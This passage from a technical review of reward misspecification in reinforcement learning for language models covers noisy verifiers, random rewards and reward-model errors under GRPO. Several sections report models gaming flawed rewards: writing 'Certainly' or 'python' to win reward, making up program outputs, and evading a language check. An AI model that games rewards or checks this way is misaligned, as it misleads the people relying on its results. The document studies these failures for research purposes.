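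A policy can also move into a region without signal after it has begun to learn. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained simulated bidders in auctions where a bid below a threshold wins nothing. In one set-up, all three runs improved substantially, but then their bids drifted below the threshold and their reward stayed near zero for the rest of training. The reward function was fixed, so these runs show that training can break down without a change in the reward, but they don't show how a policy responds to such a change.

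The main concern for reward design is groups whose answers would otherwise all get the same reward, because any small bonus has its full effect in them. Suppose all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong, and half of them use the required tags. A bonus of 0.001 for the tags gives advantages of about +1 and −1, so the model learns only formatting from that problem.

### Verifiers that make random mistakes

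So far, the reward has scored right and wrong answers correctly. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked what GRPO does when the verifier makes mistakes. Let the true-positive rate (TPR) be the chance that it accepts a right answer, and the false-positive rate (FPR) the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then right answers earn TPR on average and wrong answers earn FPR, so the difference

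J = TPR − FPR

takes the place of δ in the two-response equation. If w is the share of wrong answers and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, Rad and colleagues' equation is

dw/dt = −C · (J/σ) · [w(1 − w)]².

The factor C measures how concentrated the right and wrong answers are. With K kinds of right answer and M kinds of wrong answer, C lies between 1/K + 1/M and 2. When there is only one kind of each, C equals 2 and the result is the earlier equation divided by σ.

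The sign of the right-hand side depends only on J. If the verifier accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones (J > 0), the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. If it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate (J < 0), the share rises towards 100%. If the two rates are equal (J = 0), the share stays the same on average. Rad and colleagues summarise this by saying that, as long as J stays positive, noise affects how fast the policy learns but not the eventual outcome.

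As J falls below 0, the final policy jumps from always right to always wrong. But near J = 0 the policy changes very slowly, even though GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. That division magnifies a tiny bonus because the bonus's standard deviation is also tiny, but random verifier mistakes keep the standard deviation near 0.5. If a verifier accepts 50.5% of right answers and 49.5% of wrong ones, then (with C = 2) the share of wrong answers takes about 330 units of time to fall from 50% to 10%, compared with 2.7 for a perfect verifier. A training run of ordinary length would therefore show a gradual change around J = 0.

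Rad and colleagues say that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed, but this holds only when about half of the policy's answers are wrong. If a verifier accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones (J = 0.5), their equation implies that cutting the share of wrong answers from 50% to 10% takes 2.4 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and cutting it from 50% to 1% takes almost five times as long.

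The equations also imply that the kind of right answer that is likeliest at the start, such as a particular solution method, eventually replaces all the others. A kind's share of the right answers grows only if it is above the sum of the squares of all the kinds' shares. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, that sum is 0.38, so the first method's share grows and the other two shrink. (The wrong answers instead spread out evenly.) Sinha and colleagues found the same tendency under plain policy gradient.

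This competition can make training less sensitive to a small bonus than the optimal policy is. In the earlier example, a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time and another 20%. Any bonus for the second answer makes it the only optimal one, but by Sinha and colleagues' equation, its probability keeps falling relative to the first answer's unless the bonus exceeds about 0.23. A smaller bonus can decide the outcome only later, once groups contain only correct answers, and only if the model still gives the second answer often enough for it to be sampled.

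Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while randomly flipping the verdicts of the unit tests. They ran each setting five times, with 10,239 training problems, groups of eight and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved after training |
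|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of change agrees with the theory in every row, but the speed does not. At J = −0.1 the equation predicts much slower movement than at J = 0.3, yet the model lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model got worse it wrote longer responses, which hit the length limit and earned no reward, and that this lowered the effective J further. The table's results leave gaps on both sides of zero, so they confirm that the sign of J matters but don't show how sharp the change is.

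The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong programs does more harm than rejecting right ones. Rad and colleagues connect this with their result that error eventually falls faster when the verifier never rejects a right answer. But the verifier that never rejected right answers produced the worse model, which is the opposite of what that result would predict. Their equation explains the finding if we apply it to the start of training. When 87% of programs are wrong, a verifier that accepts 70% of them gives noisier rewards than one that accepts none, and under the equation the model learns from it less than half as fast.

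They also show that a KL penalty removes the jump at J = 0. The share of wrong answers then settles at a level that changes smoothly with J and equals the reference model's share when J is zero. These results assume that the verifier's mistakes are random, but real verifiers tend to repeat mistakes on particular kinds of answers, which a model can learn to exploit.

### Random rewards that improved some models

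If a coin toss decides every reward, right and wrong answers are equally likely to earn 1, so J = 0 and the theory predicts no drift. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. With random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding only specific wrong answers by 24.1, and rewarding any answer in the required box by 13.8.

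Other models responded differently to the same rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the random one, which gave less consistent results. OLMo2 models made significant gains only from correct rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse when the reward carried no information. Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to the Qwen2.5-Math models' tendency, already present before training, to work out answers by writing Python code that they could not run.

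| Model | Answers with code before training | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change in overall accuracy when forced to begin with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | −21.6 |

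Under random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code rose to as much as 95.6%. If its accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the gain. A reward that required only the word "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models. But rewarding wrong answers only when they contained no Python improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 as much as rewarding them without that condition, so increased code use can't be the whole explanation.

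In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues use clipping to explain why random rewards favour code in the first place. Their first version had left the exact mechanism to future work. GRPO usually makes several updates from the same batch of responses, and clipping stops it pushing up a token once the token's probability is more than about 20% above its value when the model sampled it. A token that started at 2% stops at 2.4%, but one that started at 85% would have to pass 102%, so the limit never applies to it. Because clipping holds back only the rarer tokens, behaviours that are already common can become more common even when the rewards carry no information. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer improved performance reliably, although it could still rise or fall a lot in individual runs.

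This is consistent with Rad and colleagues' mathematics. Their equation keeps only effects proportional to the learning rate and drops smaller ones, including the effect of clipping. When J = 0, the main effect is zero, so only the dropped terms remain.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got the opposite result from a similar experiment. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. They concluded that clipping can't have caused the gains.

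The calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment. Under random rewards, the ordinary part of the update averages to zero, so its sum over n updates grows only like √n, while a correction that always pushed in the same direction would grow like n. If the ordinary part of each update is 17 times as large as the correction, the two sums would be equal after about 300 updates, the length of Shao and colleagues' main runs. But the ratio could be much larger than 17, and nobody has shown that the correction pushes consistently in one direction.

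Contamination is the other main explanation. If the test problems were in a model's pretraining data, almost any training might help it recall the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.6% of them exactly, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the Qwen model was trained on newly generated arithmetic problems and improved steadily with correct rewards, but random rewards gave unstable results. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same split with a newer Qwen model. Qwen3-8B gained substantially from incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo did not.

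Shao and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 edition, which appeared after the model's training data ended, every reward except the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Some of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised evaluations of the same models, and the first discrepancy they list is in *Spurious Rewards*. Shao and colleagues also found that the model's initial accuracy depended heavily on the prompt and that even meaningless placeholder text could raise it.

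Contamination probably doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards either. Chen and colleagues found such gains in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model. Without clipping, the Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the gradients exploded at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. This is limited evidence against contamination, because Chen and colleagues say both the original Llama and R1 show signs of having seen MATH-500.

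They argue instead that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do them less damage. In a group of G responses with n correct, random rewards reduce the correct responses' total advantage by n(G − n)/G on average, compared with accurate rewards. For a group of 16, the loss is 4 when half the responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But it is also 1.75 when two are correct, so the formula doesn't distinguish strong models from weak ones. The correct responses' total advantage under random rewards is also still zero on average, so the argument can at best explain why a strong model isn't harmed, not why it improves.

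The cleanest evidence comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies*, which compared two versions of OLMo-2 7B trained on identical responses and random rewards. The problems were synthetic, so neither version could have memorised them. One version came from the end of general pretraining, and the other from shortly after the developers switched to a more carefully chosen mix of data. Each version wrote one set of responses, and each trained 16 times on both sets. On the earlier version's responses, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. On the later version's responses, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. The difference between the versions must lie in how their parameters respond to an update.

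The prompt also mattered. A slightly later version started at 20.5% accuracy and trained on strings of random tokens instead of problems. With an instruction to solve a mathematics problem around the tokens, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

The best runs are not typical, and identifying them requires a test with known answers. On the earlier version's responses, the later version's best run went from 13.5% to 80%, but the later version's average gain was only 4.5 points. Rad and colleagues' theory allows for some of this spread, because each group is a small sample whose random errors move the policy even when the average update is zero. A developer who trains once on each of two nearly identical rewards could therefore see a very large difference that the rewards did not cause. To measure reward sensitivity, researchers need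 to do several runs per reward and compare the gap between rewards with the spread among runs on the same reward.

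## Reward errors that average accuracy does not reveal

Training with every candidate reward several times takes a lot of compute, so developers usually judge a reward before training by its accuracy on a sample of outputs from the starting model or a fixed dataset. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more common, including any that the reward overrates, some of which may be almost absent from the sample. Two rewards that are equally accurate on the sample can therefore produce very different policies.

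### How much an average error can grow

Let e(y) be the difference between two rewards for a response y. The rewards could be a reward model's score and the true reward, or two versions of a training reward. A developer measures e on responses from the reference model π_ref, and training then produces a new policy π. To get the average of |e| under π, weight each reference response by w = π(y)/π_ref(y), the factor by which training changed its probability:

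E_π|e| = E_ref[w·|e|].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

E_π|e| ≤ √E_ref[e²] · √E_ref[w²].

The weights average 1 under the reference model, so E_ref[w²] equals 1 + E_ref[(w − 1)²]. That last term is the chi-squared divergence χ², a measure of how far the policy has moved. The bound is therefore

E_π|e| ≤ (root-mean-square error under π_ref) · √(1 + χ²).

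It holds as long as π writes only responses that π_ref could also have written.

Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except for one kind of bad response, which it overrates by 1. The reference model produces this kind of response once in 10,000 times, so the average error is 0.0001 and the root-mean-square error is 0.01. The table gives the error after training has made these responses more common.

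| Share of bad responses | KL divergence | χ² | Average error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (no change) | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 2,499 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 9,999 | 1 | 1 |

The bound is nearly exact in the lower rows because the policy has moved straight towards the outputs with the error. If it had moved equally far in another direction, the average error would be much smaller. Optimisation tends to move the policy in the harmful direction when the reward model overrates outputs. If the reward model had underrated these outputs by 1, the policy would have avoided them, with little loss when other good outputs exist. Average error is the same in both cases, so measuring it does not show whether the reward model overrates or underrates the outputs.

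The bound soon stops being useful as responses get longer. If χ² is 0.02 at each token, then 1 + χ² for a 500-token response is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000, and the bound allows an average error up to about 141 times the root-mean-square error that the developer measured.

When the average absolute difference between two rewards is small under both trained policies, training on the wrong reward lowers the score under the right one only slightly. If π₁ is optimal for the first reward, π₂ is optimal for the second, and e is the difference between the rewards, then π₂ scores at most E_π₁|e| + E_π₂|e| below π₁ under the first reward. The two policies can still differ greatly in style, as can policies that tie under a single reward.

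### Learned reward models in the worst case

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al.) calls a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on that distribution leads, when optimised, to a policy with regret below L. The paper measures error as a fraction of the reward's range, and regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

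Any distribution that covers every state and action is safe if ε is small enough. They prove that it is enough to have

ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) · (range of J / range of R) · D_min · L,

where J is a policy's expected total reward and D_min is the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the data. They also show that nobody can improve this condition by more than a factor of √2. Since (1 − γ) times the range of J never exceeds the range of R, the condition allows an ε of at most L·D_min/√2. With a million equally likely responses to a prompt and L = 0.1, that is 0.00000007.

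For a fixed ε, many datasets are unsafe. A dataset is unsafe if the actions of some bad policy, with regret of at least L, make up less than a fraction ε of the data. A reward model can then give those actions the maximum reward and agree with the true reward everywhere else. Its average error is below ε, but the bad policy is optimal under it. Fluri and his co-authors give the example of a chatbot that receives dangerous requests. It can give a harmful answer in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. If a hundred such styles have no outputs in common, at least one makes up no more than 1% of the data, however the developer collects it.

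They extend this result to RLHF with a KL penalty, and the exponential-tilting formula illustrates why the penalty isn't enough. At β = 0.1, a response with a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰ rises to 50% if its reward is 4.6 higher than every other response's. An error of that size adds less than 10⁻¹⁹ to the average error. The error needed to promote a response grows only logarithmically as the response gets rarer, while the effect on average accuracy shrinks in proportion to the response's probability.

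This is a worst-case analysis. Fluri and colleagues don't estimate how likely a developer is to end up with such a reward model, and they call their results weak evidence that current alignment techniques aren't ready for high-stakes use. Their results concern the optimal policy, which training may not reach because it can't reinforce a response it never samples. The more realistic danger is a response too rare to appear reliably in the reward model's data but common enough to be sampled during training. A style that the model uses once in 100,000 responses would probably occur at most once among 50,000 pairs of responses, but about ten times in a run that samples a million.

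### Heavy-tailed errors

The size of the largest errors matters as well as their frequency. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) as t grows. They prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average U with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

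The proof uses a policy that raises the total probability of responses with U > t to c/t. Each earns more than t, so together they add about c or more to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t)·log(1/P(U > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

For instance, let P(U > t) = t⁻³ and c = 10. With t = 1,000, the policy writes an extreme response 1% of the time and its KL divergence is 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, it does so 0.001% of the time and the divergence is 0.0003. Average reward rises by at least 10 in both cases. The chi-squared divergence, however, increases from about 100,000 to about 100 million, so a limit on χ² would rule these policies out.

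The policy barely changes here, staying within a total variation distance of 0.01 from the reference model. Reward rises sharply, but true utility stays about where it started. This failure comes from a wrong reward rather than a sensitive policy.

If U is light-tailed, a small KL divergence permits only a small gain in reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and utility is light-tailed with no upper limit, reducing β raises true utility without limit. Independence is essential. In one of their examples, V follows a standard normal distribution, and X is zero unless V lies between −1 and 1, where it has mean zero and a larger spread than V. Selecting for very high U then mostly selects for large errors, and the average V never rises much above 1. (They put its limit at 0, but it works out to be 1.)

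To find out which case applies to real reward models, they used two open models to score 30,000 random token sequences. They also used one of these models, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, except for an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They then searched for sequences with extreme rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

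Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising a reward model too far reduces true quality. Heavy-tailed reward errors probably don't explain this. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the errors depend on utility, meaning that the responses a reward model overrates most tend to be bad ones. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 can't produce heavy-tailed errors, but it can still ruin a policy.

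### Reward models that differ by a random seed

A reward model's errors on unusual outputs can depend on the random seed used in training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of T5, an older language model, changing only the seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining data. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, again changing only the seed. They did this for three tasks and three model sizes.

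In each set, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, accuracy on a dialogue task averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. In a summarisation task, reinforcement learning increased the reward models' disagreement about the policy's outputs, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

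The policies also differed. In the dialogue task, policies trained with three of five reward models, each with a different pretraining seed, put roughly half of their answers in list form. In the preference data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses. Part of the difference between the policies could be chance variation between runs. Still, the comparison comes closer to testing reward sensitivity than a single training run does, because the rewards came from the same recipe and data.

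Averaging the scores of several reward models helped, particularly when the models had different pretraining seeds. In a summarisation task, each reward picked the best of several samples. The picks beat the original policy's output 90% of the time when the reward averaged five models with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% with five models with different fine-tuning seeds, and 85.3% with a single model. But averaging can't remove an error that all the reward models share. Training on the averaged reward still doubled the length of summaries, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than those they rejected.

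Later tests with larger models confirm that accuracy is a poor guide. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained the same policy with reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, and the results were similarly good across that range. Only very low scores roughly predicted poor results. The model from which the reward model was trained had the strongest effect. When it differed from the model the policy started from, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the best reward model depended on the initial policy, and that the most accurate one was not always the most effective. The reward model whose scores varied most produced the largest increase in its own reward, but true reward did not rise as much because the reward model was inaccurate.

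### Delay, plateau or collapse

Verifiers allow a cleaner experiment because researchers can add an error to a perfect verifier and compare training with and without it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of three to six terms, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models started at about 20% accuracy. Training lasted 500 steps, each with 64 new problems and four responses per problem.

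They distinguish random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right, so the verifier accepts a fixed fraction of wrong answers or rejects a fixed fraction of right ones. A systematic error depends on a property of the output, such as a word or format, that a policy can learn to produce or avoid. The table shows each model's accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

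| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with LaTeX's display-equation mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects answers without that mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
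| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic rejections mostly delayed learning. In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify them. Both then improved at arithmetic. A rejection rule does more lasting harm if the policy can't get around it. For example, if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the policy learns nothing from training on that subject.

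"Delay" understates some of these results. When the verifier rejected half of all right answers, OLMo finished 13.5 points below the run with no errors. When it accepted half of all wrong answers, OLMo finished only 6.1 points below, even though J, the gap between the verifier's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, was 0.5 in both cases. False acceptances did more harm in the experiments by Rad and colleagues, but most of their models' answers were wrong. In their equation, at J = 0.5, false rejections add more noise than false acceptances once more than half of the answers are right, and OLMo's accuracy was above 50% for much of its training. Qwen's two results don't fit this explanation, though they differ by only 1.9 points.

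When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the policy learned to give answers close to the correct one, and within about 50 steps nearly all of its wrong answers were accepted. Almost all responses then earned a reward of 1, so their advantages were zero and training stalled.

Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted answers by keeping only the part above or only the part below the right answer. The verifier made fewer errors, but the trained policies were worse, especially OLMo. A one-sided range rewards the policy for drifting in one direction, which a two-sided range does not.

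These patterns held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with OLMo3-32B. They also held with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that division, which magnifies small differences, can't be the main cause of the collapse.

### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

Each word guaranteed a reward of 1, whether or not the answer was right. A policy that always answers correctly also earns 1, so it remained optimal under both verifiers. But right answers and the many wrong answers that contained the word earned the same reward, so the outcome depended on which of these responses the policy learned to write.

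When the model wrote "Certainly!" at the start of an answer, it usually went on to solve the problem in the ordinary way. Training made the word appear in every response while accuracy was still rising. After that, every response earned a reward of 1, and accuracy stopped improving. When the model used the word "python", it tended to write a short program, which it couldn't run, and then make up an output. In one example, it gave −33.0534 where the right answer was 79.637. Rewarding "python" reinforced this whole pattern, and the model stopped doing the arithmetic.

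Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger. They score outputs with the perfect verifier, compute each output's advantage within its group, and average the advantages of the outputs that contain the trigger. If we ignore differences between problems, this equals

(accuracy with the trigger − average accuracy) / standard deviation of correctness.

Suppose the average accuracy is 20%, so the standard deviation is 0.4. A phrase has a conditional advantage of +0.25 if the outputs containing it are 30% accurate, and −0.2 if they are 12% accurate.

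To test the idea, they picked 51 three-word phrases that already appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's responses and did a separate training run with each phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern.

| Trigger | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
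| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus because they spread along with correct answers. Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With "reason step by", the model just repeated its instructions over and over. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage did little harm, and "let me verify" disappeared from the model's answers.

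The difference between the last two rows looks like the competition that Sinha and colleagues describe, in which the more common of two equally rewarded outcomes grows faster. Correct answers made up about 16% of OLMo's responses at the start. A trigger at 5.9% is much less common than that, but one at 12.8% is close enough that a small difference in how training generalises could decide the result. This explanation is only rough, because every phrase tested was fairly common and 18 of the runs ended early.

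Egashira and colleagues also varied the chance that "python" would earn a false reward, a graded comparison that the test-tampering experiment lacked. At 100%, both models collapsed. At 80%, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps, but ended below the normal level. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the error and learned almost normally.

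The rewards account for Qwen's change of direction. A policy that always writes "python" earns about 0.8 when the false reward comes 80% of the time. Doing the arithmetic honestly earned only 0.2 at the start, but it earns 0.86 after successful training. An intermittent false reward can therefore be worth exploiting early in a run but not later.

The same error can also be harmless to a different model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty verifier had no effect on it. Some errors are hard for a policy to exploit. When the verifier accepted any response of a certain length, the policy usually failed to exploit this, and training was only delayed. Errors can also interact. Rejecting English answers only delayed OLMo's training, and rewarding "Certainly" on its own led to a plateau, but one combination of the two errors caused a complete collapse.

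When the perfect verifier was used once every ten steps, runs that would otherwise have plateaued still improved, but later. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the trigger stayed in the model's answers anyway. Once every response contains the trigger, the faulty verifier gives them all the same reward, so the model learns only from the steps that use the perfect verifier.

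Real verifiers have exploitable errors too. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a language-model judge approved stock openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed under the same kind of judge, mostly into empty responses. All ten runs used the same reward, so chance probably determined which ones found the error in time to exploit it.

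### Studies that disagree about random noise

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, concluded that random errors do little harm. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards of all responses to a random share of the problems. With rewards reversed on 40% of the problems, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for accurate rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, the model failed to learn.

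They suggest that wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them helps somewhat. As a test, they ignored correctness and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "we know that". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the model kept rechecking its work until it ran out of space. This reward's errors are systematic, and the result fits Egashira and colleagues' account if the phrases were correlated with correct answers at first but not once the model overused them.

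Their main result may not carry over to other models. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on only 30% of problems, although J was still 0.4. Contamination could also have made it easier for a Qwen model to do well on MATH-500. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new arithmetic problems with every reward reversed, the model's performance collapsed quickly, as J = −1 predicts.

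The effect of reward errors also depends on whether the verifier reverses all the rewards in a group or only individual ones. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Plesner and colleagues, reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2. Lv and colleagues, by contrast, expected individual reversals to do little more than slow convergence. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain why individual reversals did more harm. If all eight responses to a problem are right, reversing all eight rewards leaves them equal, so the model learns nothing from the group, but reversing only one gives a correct response an advantage of −2.6.

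Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* that reward noise is harmful but can be corrected. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of the study's uncorrected runs, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9, so the noise damaged abilities outside the training task.

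One of their two corrections replaces the observed reward r with

(r − FPR) / J,

where FPR is the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers. If it accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 40% of right ones, J is 0.4. An accepted answer then gets 2 and a rejected one gets −0.5. The corrected reward averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, as an accurate reward would. The price is more variation, which grows as J shrinks.

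Correcting rewards by subtracting one constant and dividing by another has no effect on GRPO's advantages, because GRPO then subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Developers therefore have to apply the correction after that step, where Egashira and colleagues say it effectively changes the learning rate. That can make up for a delay, but it can't remove the incentive to write "python".

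The other correction uses only the rate of false rejections, which a small language model can estimate during training by rechecking some rejected answers. Cai and colleagues found this version faster and more stable under heavy noise. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected certain formats, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also estimates how often rewards are reversed and adjusts the update.

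More computation doesn't necessarily remove the damage, even when the reward errors are random. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with random reward errors and many more responses per problem, and both still performed worse than models trained on accurate rewards. A KL penalty can also make the loss permanent, because the share of wrong answers then settles at a level that depends on J.

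The corrections also fail when the errors match the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given. With 10% of the answers replaced, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points, and with all of them replaced it fell by 9.8 points. The correction based on false rejections didn't help, even when it used the true error rates. The model can easily repeat its own mistake and be rewarded for it, but it rarely writes an answer that matches a random wrong number.

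### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Systematic false rewards don't always spread. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared two sets of tests for MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. The original set has about three tests per problem and lets many wrong programs through. The stricter set has about 105 different tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct five times with each set, each time for 400 steps on the same 250 problems, and fixed the main hypotheses before collecting the data.

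The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new problems scored with the stricter tests, models trained with those tests finished only 0.20 points ahead of models trained with the original tests (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The share of falsely rewarded programs stayed at its initial level throughout training, even when Zhang doubled the length of training.

The false rewards were concentrated on certain problems, and a check that takes little compute could identify these problems before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards that each problem later produced. The share of false rewards was 43.8 percentage points higher on problems the check flagged than on the others. According to Gupta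 and Joshi, repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems removes about half of these false rewards.

Zhang reviewed all 2,821 falsely rewarded programs and judged just under half to be genuinely wrong. The rest failed the stricter tests for other reasons, such as faults in the tests themselves. In the largest category, all 55 programs were different, and none looked like an attempt to cheat. This probably explains why the errors didn't spread, since a bug that three tests miss on one problem earns no reward on the next, whereas "Certainly" works on every problem.

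Unlike most of the evidence so far, this experiment trained one starting model on two known rewards, with repeats, and found almost no difference in accuracy. The policies may still have differed in other ways, and the experiment used small models and short programs. The concentration of false rewards also appeared in two other model families. Zhang also found that the Qwen model's performance on leaky problems improved less under the original tests, but this did not clearly appear in the other families.

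### Which error statistics predict the outcome

A reward model's average accuracy is at best a rough guide to whether it will train a good policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse than it had been before training, while those with at least 92% improved it. Lv and colleagues found that a policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model had a net win rate of only 4% over one trained with a 75% accurate model, but 25% over one trained with a 65% accurate model. The less accurate reward models also gave less varied scores, so the experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of a weaker training signal.

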